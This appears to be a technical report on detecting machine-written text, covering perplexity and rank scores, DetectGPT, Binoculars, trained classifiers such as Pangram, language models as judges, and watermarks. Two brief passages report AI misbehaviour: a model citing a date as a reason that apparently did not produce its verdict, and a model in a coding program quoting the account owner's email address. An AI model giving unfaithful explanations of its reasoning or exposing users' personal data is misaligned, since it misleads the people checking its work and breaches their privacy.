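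The study included no reviews like the one from the honest guest who had a model polish her account, and its classifier would probably have called such a review deceptive. Jaeger and colleagues' study has a different gap, because all 1,000 of its articles were false. If their classifier is working properly, it should label half of those articles "human", so that label is no reason to believe an article.

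Testing whether signs of machine writing reveal false text requires keeping the machine the same and varying whether its text is true. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster et al., 2020) does this for two ordinary uses of a language model, continuing a text and helping to edit one. In both, the model's contribution was sometimes accurate and sometimes introduced false information. Classifiers based on style could tell machine text from human text with up to 95% accuracy, but the model's true text from its false text with only 71%.

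If errors were equally common on both sides, a detector with 95% accuracy would be 19 times as likely to label a machine text "machine" as it would a human text. A detector with 71% accuracy would be only about 2.4 times as likely to label a false text "false" as it would a true one. Schuster and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting false text to the fact that people change their style when they deceive, while a model writes in much the same way whatever its user intends. This is plausible because writing a falsehood takes a model no extra effort.

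The models in that experiment are several generations old, but a later result supports the same conclusion. In Macko's test of 16 newer models, the choice of false story made little difference to how often detectors flagged the texts. This is weaker support than a repeat of the original test would be, because Macko's test did not compare true texts with false ones.

Machine authorship can still help predict whether a text is true, but how much it helps depends on who is using the models in that setting. For example, two travel sites might each have 1,000 reviews, 200 of them machine-written. On the first site, 20 of the machine-written reviews and 80 of the 800 human ones are false. Both rates are 10%, so even a perfect detector of machine writing would not help identify false reviews. On the second site, a seller of fake reviews posted many of the machine-written ones, and 160 of the 200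 are false. A machine-written review there has an 80% chance of being false, even though its wording may be identical to that of a review on the first site.

A platform can tell which site it resembles only through an independent check of some of its machine-written reviews. If Tripadvisor is right that most of its AI-written reviews are honest, it is closer to the first site. The wider web is probably closer to the first as well, since Graphite estimates that models now generate half of the articles published online, and most of those are more likely to be dull than fraudulent.

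Style matters more when the false claim is about the author. If a message appears to come from a colleague who writes in short, careless sentences, polished prose full of "furthermore" is a reason to call her and check that she sent it. If a hotel review describes a two-night stay in March and its wording suggests that a model wrote all of it, the platform has a reason to ask for proof of the booking.

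## Scoring a text by its word probabilities

A list of telltale words goes out of date as models change. Zero-shot detectors need neither a list nor training examples. They run a text through a language model and measure how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. This works because text generators favour probable tokens, while people choose words for other reasons.

### Average surprise and perplexity

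The surprise of a token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. Here are two texts of five tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | |
| Text A, surprise in bits | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
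| Text B, probability | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.03125 | 0.5 | |
| Text B, surprise in bits | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |

Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale:

*perplexity* = 2^(*average surprise*)

Text A has a perplexity of about 3 and text B a perplexity of 8. A text also has a perplexity of 8 if every token is one of eight equally likely choices.

The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold, so it would flag text A before text B. Investigators seldom know which model wrote a text, so they usually compute the probabilities with a different one, called the scoring model. Even small, old models such as GPT-2 can be used for scoring. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) attributes this to overlap between their training data and that of newer models.

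Perplexity alone is a moderately good guide to whether a machine wrote a text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested average token probability, which carries the same information, on news articles written by five models. The AUROC averaged 0.83, even though the model that wrote each article also scored it.

### GLTR: how high each word ranks

A probability of 0.1 can mean different things. The token may be the model's first choice among thousands of plausible ones, or a distant second to a token with a probability of 0.9. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, therefore also used a token's rank:

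*rank* = 1 + *number of tokens with a higher probability*

If only "good" and "generous" are more probable than "cold" after "the breakfast was", then "cold" has rank 3. The GLTR program colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. Human text should contain more red and purple words than machine text, because common sampling settings make a model less likely to produce improbable words.

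In a test on 300 texts, half of them written by humans, the ranks gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts.

GLTR also helped people judge whether a text was machine-generated. The accuracy of 35 students rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. Every student saw the uncoloured texts first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

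The method depends on the generator avoiding rare words. The GPT-2 texts in the test were generated with a low temperature or a limit of 40 candidate tokens, both of which have this effect. Text sampled from the whole vocabulary is harder to detect this way. Scores based on ranks also need a suitable threshold. Log Rank, which averages the logarithms of these ranks, flagged nearly every human document in the test by Dycke and colleagues.

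### DetectGPT: what happens when the text changes slightly

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that machine text sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change makes it less probable to the model that wrote it. Human text doesn't have this tendency, so if a guest wrote that the breakfast was "tepid", replacing the word with "good" may well make her sentence more probable.

To test a text, DetectGPT hides pairs of neighbouring words until about 15% of the text is missing, and a second model fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times and calculates

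*d* = log *p*(original) − *average of* log *p*(altered versions)

Suppose a review has a log₂ probability of −160 and its altered versions average −172. Then *d* is 12, which suggests that a machine wrote the review. If another review has a log₂ probability of −200 and its altered versions average −199, *d* is −1, which suggests a human author. The program also divides *d* by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores, which slightly improves the results.

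This raised the average AUROC on the news articles from 0.83 to 0.97. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 even with nearly a quarter of the machine text replaced.

The alterations have to be sensible, because random words would make any text less probable, including a human one, and shrink the difference that DetectGPT measures. The method also needs about 100 altered versions of each text, and it works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, which investigators can rarely arrange.

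### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each word with its alternatives

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, did without the rewrites. Their program keeps the text as it is and compares each token with the others the model could have chosen at that point:

*score* = (log *p*(text) − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the average log probability that randomly sampled tokens would have in the same positions, and σ is the standard deviation.

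For example, suppose at each of five positions one token has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.25 each. A sampled token has a log₂ probability of −1 half the time and −2 the other half, so its mean is −1.5 and its variance is 0.25. Over five positions, μ is −7.5 and σ is √1.25, or about 1.12. A text that uses the most probable token every time has a log₂ probability of −5 and a score of 2.2. A text that uses it only twice has a log₂ probability of −8 and a score of −0.4.

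A text that used the most probable token at all 20 positions would score 4.5. Small preferences add up faster than chance variation, so the method works better on longer texts.

Subtracting μ corrects for context, because a probable word is weaker evidence of machine generation when the context allows almost no other. Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0. The table gives AUROCs from their tests.

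| Method | Five open models, each scoring its own text | ChatGPT, different scoring model | GPT-4, different scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With a different scoring model, DetectGPT did worse than the plain average it was meant to improve on. Fast-DetectGPT did better than both, and it took about four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. It caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a threshold that flagged 1% of human stories.

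If a program sampled tokens exactly in proportion to the scoring model's probabilities, its texts would average a score of zero. Detection therefore depends on generators choosing the most likely tokens more often than those probabilities imply, as they do at low temperatures.

The choice of scoring model also affects detection. Developers of commercial models often keep most of the word probabilities private. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing ones so that Fast-DetectGPT can use these models for scoring.

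### Binoculars: allowing for a prompt nobody can see

A detector has the text but not the prompt that produced it, which can make machine-generated text look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the "capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Both words are expected if you know the prompt, but without it the combination is very improbable, so the text has a high perplexity and looks human. A generated hotel review would also have a high perplexity if the seller had asked for a lost parrot and a brass band.

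Binoculars allows for this by dividing the text's surprise by the surprise one would expect in that context. It uses two closely related models, by default two versions of Falcon-7B:

*score* = *average surprise of the text* ÷ *average cross-surprise*

Cross-surprise (the paper calls it log cross-perplexity) measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. At each position it is

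−Σ *q*(*w*) × log₂ *p*(*w*)

where *q* and *p* are the two models' probabilities for a token *w*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If *q* gives three tokens 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and *p* gives them 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the cross-surprise is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 bits.

In an odd passage many continuations are possible, so the expected surprise rises along with the actual surprise. Two reviews may both have an average surprise of 3.0 bits. If the cross-surprise is 4.0 bits for the first and 3.0 for the second, dividing by it gives scores of 0.75 and 1.0. Binoculars flags texts that score below about 0.9, so it flags only the first. The capybara text was more surprising than the average human text, but it scored 0.73, so Binoculars flagged it. DetectGPT classified it as human.

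On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging only 0.01% of human ones. Unusual styles had little effect on detection. For example, telling a model to write like a pirate lowered sensitivity by about one percentage point.

Binoculars does worse in languages that its scoring models handle badly. It missed much of the machine text in Urdu and Bulgarian, although it flagged few human texts. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35, higher than the human average of about 1. A high score therefore shows only that a model like Falcon would be unlikely to write the text, not that a person wrote it.

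### Why formulaic human writing looks machine-made

A model trained on hotel reviews gives a high probability to nearly every word of "We had a lovely stay and would definitely recommend this hotel to friends and family," because thousands of guests have written something similar. Formal genres are also predictable. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors were especially likely to flag the literature reviews in academic papers, presumably because these follow a formula.

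People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. Hans and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Schnell adds that the essays flagged by all seven detectors in that study had significantly lower perplexity. When revision raised the essays' perplexity, false positives fell sharply.

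Famous texts are an extreme case because models have memorised them. The US Constitution scored 0.76 on Binoculars, and the detector flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. Dividing by the expected surprise doesn't solve this problem. Suppose both models give the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. The expected surprise is 0.47 bits, but the actual surprise is 0.15 bits, so the ratio is about 0.32.

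Binoculars was much more accurate on ordinary non-native writing. It correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, both before and after someone had corrected the grammar. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a larger test on about 105,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022, mostly academic papers and application essays. Nearly all of them predate ChatGPT, so every flag counts as a false positive.

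| Detector | Originals flagged | Flagged after professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The absolute rates don't show how well the methods would do with well-chosen thresholds. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. They also included no machine-written texts, so Binoculars might have a near-zero rate because it flags hardly any text at that threshold, whether human or machine-written. The effect of editing is more informative, because the threshold was the same before and after. Human editors made the writing smoother, and Fast-DetectGPT then flagged 6.4 percentage points more of it.

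### ARB: written by a model or rewritten by one

Most of the tests above compared human texts with texts that a model had written from scratch. The benchmark *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, July 2026) added rewrites. It used 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, in equal numbers from news, fiction and the web. Four models each produced three more versions of every text: a new text on the same topic, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own new text. For the rewrites, Perrone and Romano instructed the models to keep the meaning and change the wording and sentence structure where possible.

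The table shows the share of machine versions that each detector caught when it flagged 1% of the human originals, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% (0.990) | 93.5% (0.983) |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 78.3% (0.971) | 83.0% (0.952) |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 30.8% (0.874) | 15.1% (0.666) |

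The unseen prompt probably explains part of the drop. Rewriting alone doesn't explain it, since both detectors still caught most of the machine texts that a model had rewritten. When a model rewrites a guest's review, the review is the prompt. Its names, events and order carry over into the new version, and a scoring model without access to the original cannot predict them. Perrone and Romano do not test this explanation. They point out that the models changed the human texts more heavily than their own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human content.

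Whether these missed rewrites count as errors again depends on the definition of machine-written text. A platform that doesn't want to flag honest guests might be glad that Binoculars misses 85% of such rewrites, but the detector would miss them just as easily if the original review were dishonest.

The high figures for direct generation come from favourable conditions. The four generators were small open models from 2024, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the scoring models were of similar size. The result is weak evidence about how well the method detects text written or rewritten by the much larger commercial models of 2026. Perrone and Romano also set the threshold from the human texts in the test, separately for each kind of writing. With 600 human texts of each kind, a 1% rate allows six false positives, so a handful of unusual texts determines the threshold.

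Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.874 means that it still scored the rewritten human text above the untouched one in about 87% of random pairs. But so many untouched texts also scored high that a threshold strict enough to flag few of them could not catch most of the rewrites.

### When the score is still worth computing

These scores are most useful for measuring large collections. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied Binoculars and a trained detector to a sample of 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. The researchers wanted detectors that make different mistakes, and left out a commercial detector partly because its errors were too similar to the trained detector's. They used pages from before 2022, when machine text was rare, to help estimate how often each detector flagged human writing. After correcting for false positives and false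 negatives, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited.

An estimate of this kind can be accurate even if the detector mislabels many pages, as long as its error rates are known and it is reasonably sensitive. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars only on pages with English text, because it caught just 15% of machine texts in other languages.

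A score can also help when nobody has labelled examples to train a detector on, as with reviews on a new platform. The platform can set a threshold using only reviews that it knows people wrote. *NormDetect* (2026) calibrates its threshold this way. It also reports that detectors lose much of their sensitivity at the low false-positive rates that platforms need, such as 0.1%, and that several flag too many human posts in some sections of a site. The known human reviews should therefore cover every kind of review the platform receives.

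Scoring a text takes a modest amount of computation, but this adds up over millions of texts. According to *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each need two passes through a language model, plus a calculation over the entire vocabulary at every position. The scoring models are easy to replace, and *SPADE* (2026) runs both methods with newer pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Each new pair needs its own threshold because the scores depend on the models.

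This method works best for a company checking whether its own model wrote a text. The company has the model's exact probabilities, and if it also knows the prompt, it can include the prompt in the calculation and avoid the capybara problem.

Trained detectors and the newest language models are usually a better choice than a perplexity score for a dispute over a single English text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports 94% to 95% accuracy on wording for three current models. A perplexity score is little help with the 20-word hotel review from March, because the text is short and its phrases are common in both human and machine reviews.

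## Using trained classifiers and language models as detectors

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and machine writing from labelled examples. Its developers collect texts by people, generate others with language models, and adjust a neural network until it gives high scores to the machine texts and low scores to the human ones. They do not have to decide in advance which features, such as probable words or em dashes, should count.

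The examples determine what the network learns. If all the human texts were hotel reviews and all the machine texts were essays, the network could tell them apart by looking for the word "hotel".

### Training on matched pairs

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs tries to prevent this. The company started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when machine text was still rare. More than half were reviews of businesses and products. For each human text in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror", a text on the same subject of about the same length. The mirror of a three-star, 80-word restaurant review would be another three-star review of the same restaurant, also about 80 words long. Some mirrors began with the human author's opening sentences, which pushed the model towards that author's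 style.

Both texts in a pair share a topic and a length, so the network has to learn other differences between them. Emi and Spero also removed stock openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay", which would have made the machine texts easy to identify.

### What a classifier can wrongly learn

Without such precautions, a classifier may do very well on the kind of text it was trained on and fail on other kinds. *M4* (2023) trained one on Wikipedia articles, and it labelled 99.6% of new Wikipedia texts correctly. On texts from the how-to site WikiHow, its accuracy was 47.8%, because it caught only 1.2% of the machine-written ones. A classifier trained on scientific papers caught every machine-written Wikipedia article but also flagged about 89% of the human-written ones.

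Formatting can mislead a classifier too. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) counted only line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes in several test collections. In three collections of scientific papers, these counts alone separated human from machine texts with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.997. The formatting differed because of how researchers had gathered the documents. For example, text copied from a PDF often has a line break at the end of every printed line, which a model's output lacks.

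In *CrisisFake* (2026), a collection of social media posts about disasters, 10.8% of the machine texts and none of the human ones contained a stray retweet marker. The researchers' clean-up had deleted the usernames that followed it. A program that looked only for this marker would catch those machine texts with no false positives, but it would be useless on any other collection.

Developers can standardise spaces and quotation marks, but they cannot remove every difference between two sets of texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many detectors learn the features of the machine texts in their training data rather than those of machine text in general. It also finds that technical writing, with its limited vocabulary, can cause false positives.

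### Hard-negative mining

Adding more random examples to the training set eventually stops improving accuracy. Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at about 400,000 texts, and even a million did not raise it above 98%. Most texts are so easy to classify that the network learns nothing more from them.

They therefore searched for the difficult ones, a method called hard-negative mining:

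1. Train a first classifier on 360,000 texts, made up of human originals and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the large pool of human texts and collect up to 10,000 from each genre that it wrongly flags.
3. Have language models write a mirror of each of these, and add both versions to the training set.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat the process until it stops improving.

The new mirrors are important. If the developers added only the human texts, the classifier could learn that anything on those subjects is human.

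| Kind of human text | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| English as a second language | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| All kinds, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

Among 100,000 human reviews, false flags would fall from 1,810 to 20. The company measured these rates on about four million human texts that it had kept out of training, so the classifier had not simply memorised its earlier mistakes. Emails were not in the training set, but their false-positive rate also fell, from 6.6% to 0.8% or less (the paper gives two figures).

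The comparison includes only human texts, so it does not show whether the retrained classifier missed more machine text. The company separately tested the finished classifier at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts. It caught more than 97% of the texts from each of eight models.

### Pangram's current figures

The company's own *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that its newer classifier wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of machine texts. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the 0.0041% figure comes from a million English web texts, which would mean about 41 false flags.

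The company also reports an AUROC of 0.9916, probably from a harder test. The reported error rates are so low that, in at least 99.6% of random pairs of one machine text and one human text, the machine text would score above the threshold and the human text below it. The AUROC on the same texts would therefore be at least 0.996.

An outside check supports the company's low false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the older web pages in their study, and it flagged two. At the company's rate, it would have flagged about one, and the difference could easily be chance. But the classifier caught only 71% of the machine texts in their non-English test, so its English results are a poor guide to other languages.

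### Degrees of machine editing

Early detectors had to call a polished review either human or machine-written. Pangram 4 has a category in between, "AI-assisted", and estimates the probability of each category. It then combines them into one score:

*score* = *p*(AI-generated) + 0.5 × *p*(AI-assisted)

Suppose the program gives one review a probability of 0.8 of being assisted, 0.1 of being fully generated and 0.1 of being human, and gives another a probability of 0.5 of being fully generated and 0.5 of being human. Both reviews score 0.5. The first guest probably had help with her review, but the second review is as likely to be generated as human, so an investigator needs the separate probabilities or at least the label. The program also reports high, medium or low confidence, but eesel AI quotes the company's warning that these levels are not calibrated probabilities.

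The company decides whether an edited text counts as assisted by comparing short runs of words before and after editing, allowing for near matches. Texts with only very light corrections still count as human.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the company's documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes machine translations and reference lists from the classifier's scope. eesel AI also lists texts of fewer than 50 words as excluded. The review of the two nights in March is therefore too short, and an honest guest's review would also be excluded if she wrote it in Polish and had a model translate it.

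### An outside test of four detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older free one based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Both are economists at the University of Chicago, and they declared no conflict of interest. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, news, blogs, novels and résumés. Four language models from 2025 each wrote a version of every passage with similar content and length.

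The table gives the false-positive rate for three kinds of text and, after the slash, the share of machine-written texts missed. That share varied with the model that wrote the texts.

| Detector | Amazon reviews | Restaurant reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% / 0% to 0.5% | 0.8% / 0% to 2.0% | 0.1% / 0% to 0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% / 0% to 1.6% | 2.2% / 0% to 4.5% | 0.3% / 0% to 1.0% |
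| GPTZero | 2.4% / 0.5% to 5.0% | 1.0% / 2.0% to 7.0% | 1.0% / 0% to 1.7% |
| RoBERTa | 30.6% / 26% to 51% | 51.8% / 17% to 33% | 77.8% / 6% to 14% |

The RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2 output, and these results show how poorly a classifier can perform on text from newer models. The commercial detectors did well even on Amazon reviews, which averaged only about 80 words.

These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, however, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best threshold for each genre using the same passages on which they then measured its errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a customer who used one threshold for everything would see more errors. There were also only 100 human restaurant reviews, so a single odd one could change a detector's false-positive rate on them by one percentage point.

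### How the design of a test changes the ranking

Pangram ranked first throughout that table, but second place depends on the measure. GPTZero flagged fewer human-written restaurant reviews than OriginalityAI but more human-written Amazon reviews. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Imas recommend GPTZero to users who mainly want few false positives and OriginalityAI to those who want the higher AUROC.

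Stowe and Patil (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Spotlights and Blindspots*. They tested 15 detection models from six systems, along with seven they trained themselves, on seven English test sets and three collections of human creative writing. Nearly all the systems were good at something, but none was best at everything, and the rankings changed considerably with the dataset and the measure. Overall, the detectors did poorly on new human writing in areas where a false accusation would be especially harmful.

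Researchers must also decide how to count intermediate verdicts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles and counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as machine-written. The research institute Epoch AI, which also tested detectors on imitations of a particular author's style, counted a machine text as caught only if the verdict was a plain "AI", so a "mixed" verdict would have been a miss.

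Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of the newspaper articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram flagged as machine-generated an article that GPTZero classified as human-written. Nobody knew who had really written those articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

### Asking a language model

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story, and many people mocked the magazine. They had some reason to, since general chatbots had been poor detectors. In the 2025 experiment on Amazon reviews, seven of them caught only 9% of the fakes.

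In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, published in December 2026, Atrey Desai and 11 colleagues gave language models one document at a time, with no examples, web search or other tools. Each model had to estimate how much of the wording and how much of the ideas came from a machine. An estimate of at least half counted as a verdict of "machine".

Ten language models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web pages. Machines had written 16,149 of the documents entirely and rewritten or polished another 8,539.

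| Detector | Fully machine-written texts caught | Rewritten or polished texts caught | English human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | not scored | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |

The last column covers 9,687 human documents. Pangram flagged none of them and Carbon flagged one. Even with zero errors in a sample of this size, a detector's true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%, so the test can't show which of the two is less likely to flag human writing.

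The researchers excluded 2,002 human documents from that column, mainly because machine translation might have affected them. Including them brings the error rate on human texts to about 0.3% for Carbon and about 0.1% for Pangram, though it is uncertain whether the extra flags are mistakes.

The benchmarks counted a human text as machine-written after any pass through a model, even one that changed only 2% of the words. Pangram's definition of machine-written text requires heavier editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on those texts.

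Most of the benchmarks were public, so the models' training data might have included some of the documents. To check, the team tested the detectors on 200 newer stories, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Memorization therefore probably does not explain the results.

One of the authors, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs and co-wrote both of its technical reports, and the company gave the project free credits. Another author works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The study still reports a result unfavorable to Pangram, that rivals match it at a much lower price. Independent replication would be useful, particularly for the false-positive rates. The collection also includes nearly 2,000 documents from Jabarian and Imas's test, so the two studies are not fully independent.

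### Judging ideas and naming the lab

The models could tell whether a text's ideas came from a human or a machine about as well as IdeaLens, the detector built for that purpose. Averaged over the four combinations of human and machine ideas and wording, Sol's accuracy was 90% and IdeaLens's was 87%. Only 50 documents had machine ideas in human wording, but they counted for a quarter of the average. Sol classified 36 of them correctly and IdeaLens 34. The results on fully machine-written texts are better evidence for Sol's lead. Sol recognised the ideas as a machine's in 92.5% of these texts, and IdeaLens did so in 85%.

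Claude Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on every document, so it was tested on a sample of 860, where it scored 97% at judging whether the ideas came from a human or a machine. The sample included 50 stories with machine ideas in human wording, and Fable judged 49 of them correctly.

The team also tested whether Opus 5.5 could identify which company's model had written a text. They had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Opus 5.5 named the correct lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from the other eight labs. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output and the new model picks up the other's style.

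Exact models were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Attributing a text to Claude can suggest which company to ask for records, but it is weak evidence if a model distilled from Claude could have written the text.

### Choosing between a classifier and a language model

Neither kind of detector is clearly more accurate on long English texts any longer. Small differences in false positive rates still matter for a platform that screens millions of texts. With a false positive rate of 0.10%, Sol would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million human-written texts.

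Language models are cheaper than trained classifiers. The documents in Desai and colleagues' study averaged 751 words, and checking 1,000 of them cost $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram at standard prices. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas found Pangram the cheapest of the three commercial detectors per machine text caught, but its price rose two- to tenfold with version 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake...*. Prices also vary widely among language models, from about $2 per 1,000 documents for DeepSeek to $195 for Fable 5.2.

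Language models can explain a verdict by quoting passages and stating what each suggests. This gives an investigator something to check, but the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date from before language models existed as its reason for calling a text human. When it gave this reason for a human text that a model had rewritten, its accuracy at judging who wrote the wording fell from 80% to 35%. Yet changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of its verdicts on wording, no more than repeating the question did. The model may have added the date as a justification after reaching its verdict.

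Using Pangram or a leading language model normally means sending texts to another company. A language model adds a risk because it may recognise the writer. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews of scientific papers. In an early trial through a coding program, a model quoted the account owner's email address. Organisations can avoid sending texts away by running ProseLens, a free trained classifier, on their own computers. It caught 94% of fully machine-written texts and flagged 0.03% of human-written English texts, but missed more than half of the rewritten texts.

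Both kinds of detector change often. Pangram reported that version 3.3 was better at recognising long machine texts but slightly more likely to flag human writing that had gone through Google Translate. The Decoder reported that version 3 would be available until 30 September 2026, after which nobody could repeat an old check with it. Language models change even faster. On the 860-document sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 was 55% accurate at judging wording, while GPT-5.2 from 2025 was 75% accurate. An investigator should record the detector's version with every verdict, along with the exact instructions given to a language model, and retest the detector after each update.

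### Authorship verdicts and deceit

None of these results measures deceit, because the researchers labelled their texts only by who or what wrote them. Emi and Spero themselves warn that AI detection is not a reliable way to establish facts.

Judging the origin of the ideas separately from the origin of the prose still does not separate honest text from deceptive text. If a model writes up one guest's true notes and a fraudster's invented ones, a perfect detector would label both as human ideas in machine prose.

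## Checking for a watermark or a generation record

Detectors such as Pangram work without help from the company whose model may have written a text. That company can make detection easier by watermarking the model's word choices or by keeping a copy of everything the model writes. Usually, only the company and those it gives access to can check a text for the watermark or compare it with the saved copies.

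### How a key changes the word choices

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that adds three steps before the model picks each token:

1. A function turns the previous token and a secret key into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for that combination.
2. The program uses this number to split the vocabulary into favoured tokens, here half of them, and the rest.
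3. It multiplies the probability of every favoured token by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they add to 1.

The factor is *e*^δ, where δ (delta) sets the strength of the watermark. At δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. In the earlier breakfast example, the probabilities were 0.6 for "good", 0.3 for "generous" and 0.1 for "cold". If the key favours the last two, "good" falls to 0.17 and "generous" rises to 0.62. The favoured tokens change with the preceding word, so "good" may be favoured elsewhere, and readers won't notice the same words turning up everywhere.

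The watermark has little effect where one word is almost certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack", its probability falls only to 0.93 when the key favours every alternative.

### Counting the favoured words

The checker needs the key but not the model. A program recreates the split at each position and counts how many of the text's tokens were favoured. People who don't know the key will use favoured tokens about half the time, so the test measures how far the count exceeds half:

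*z* = (*favoured tokens* − *T*/2) ÷ √(*T*/4)

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and √(*T*/4) is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text.

| Length | Favoured tokens | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 130 (65%) | 100 | 7.07 | 4.24 |
| 40 tokens | 26 (65%) | 20 | 3.16 | 1.90 |

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of 200 tokens would have 130 or more favoured tokens. But about one in 25 unmarked texts of 40 tokens would have 26 or more, so the shorter text is weak evidence of a watermark even though its share of favoured tokens is the same.

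Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of *z* = 4, which would wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. A text with 65% favoured tokens reaches this threshold at about 178 tokens. A 40-token message would need 33 favoured tokens to reach it.

The team tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small open model, with δ at 2. An average of 159.5 tokens per passage were favoured, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. The passages it missed were mostly ones in which the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised human text.

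Repetition can cause false positives. If the watermark favours "Bristol" after "Hotel", a guest who writes "Hotel Bristol" ten times adds ten favoured tokens to the count without using a model. Detectors can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

### How SynthID-Text differs

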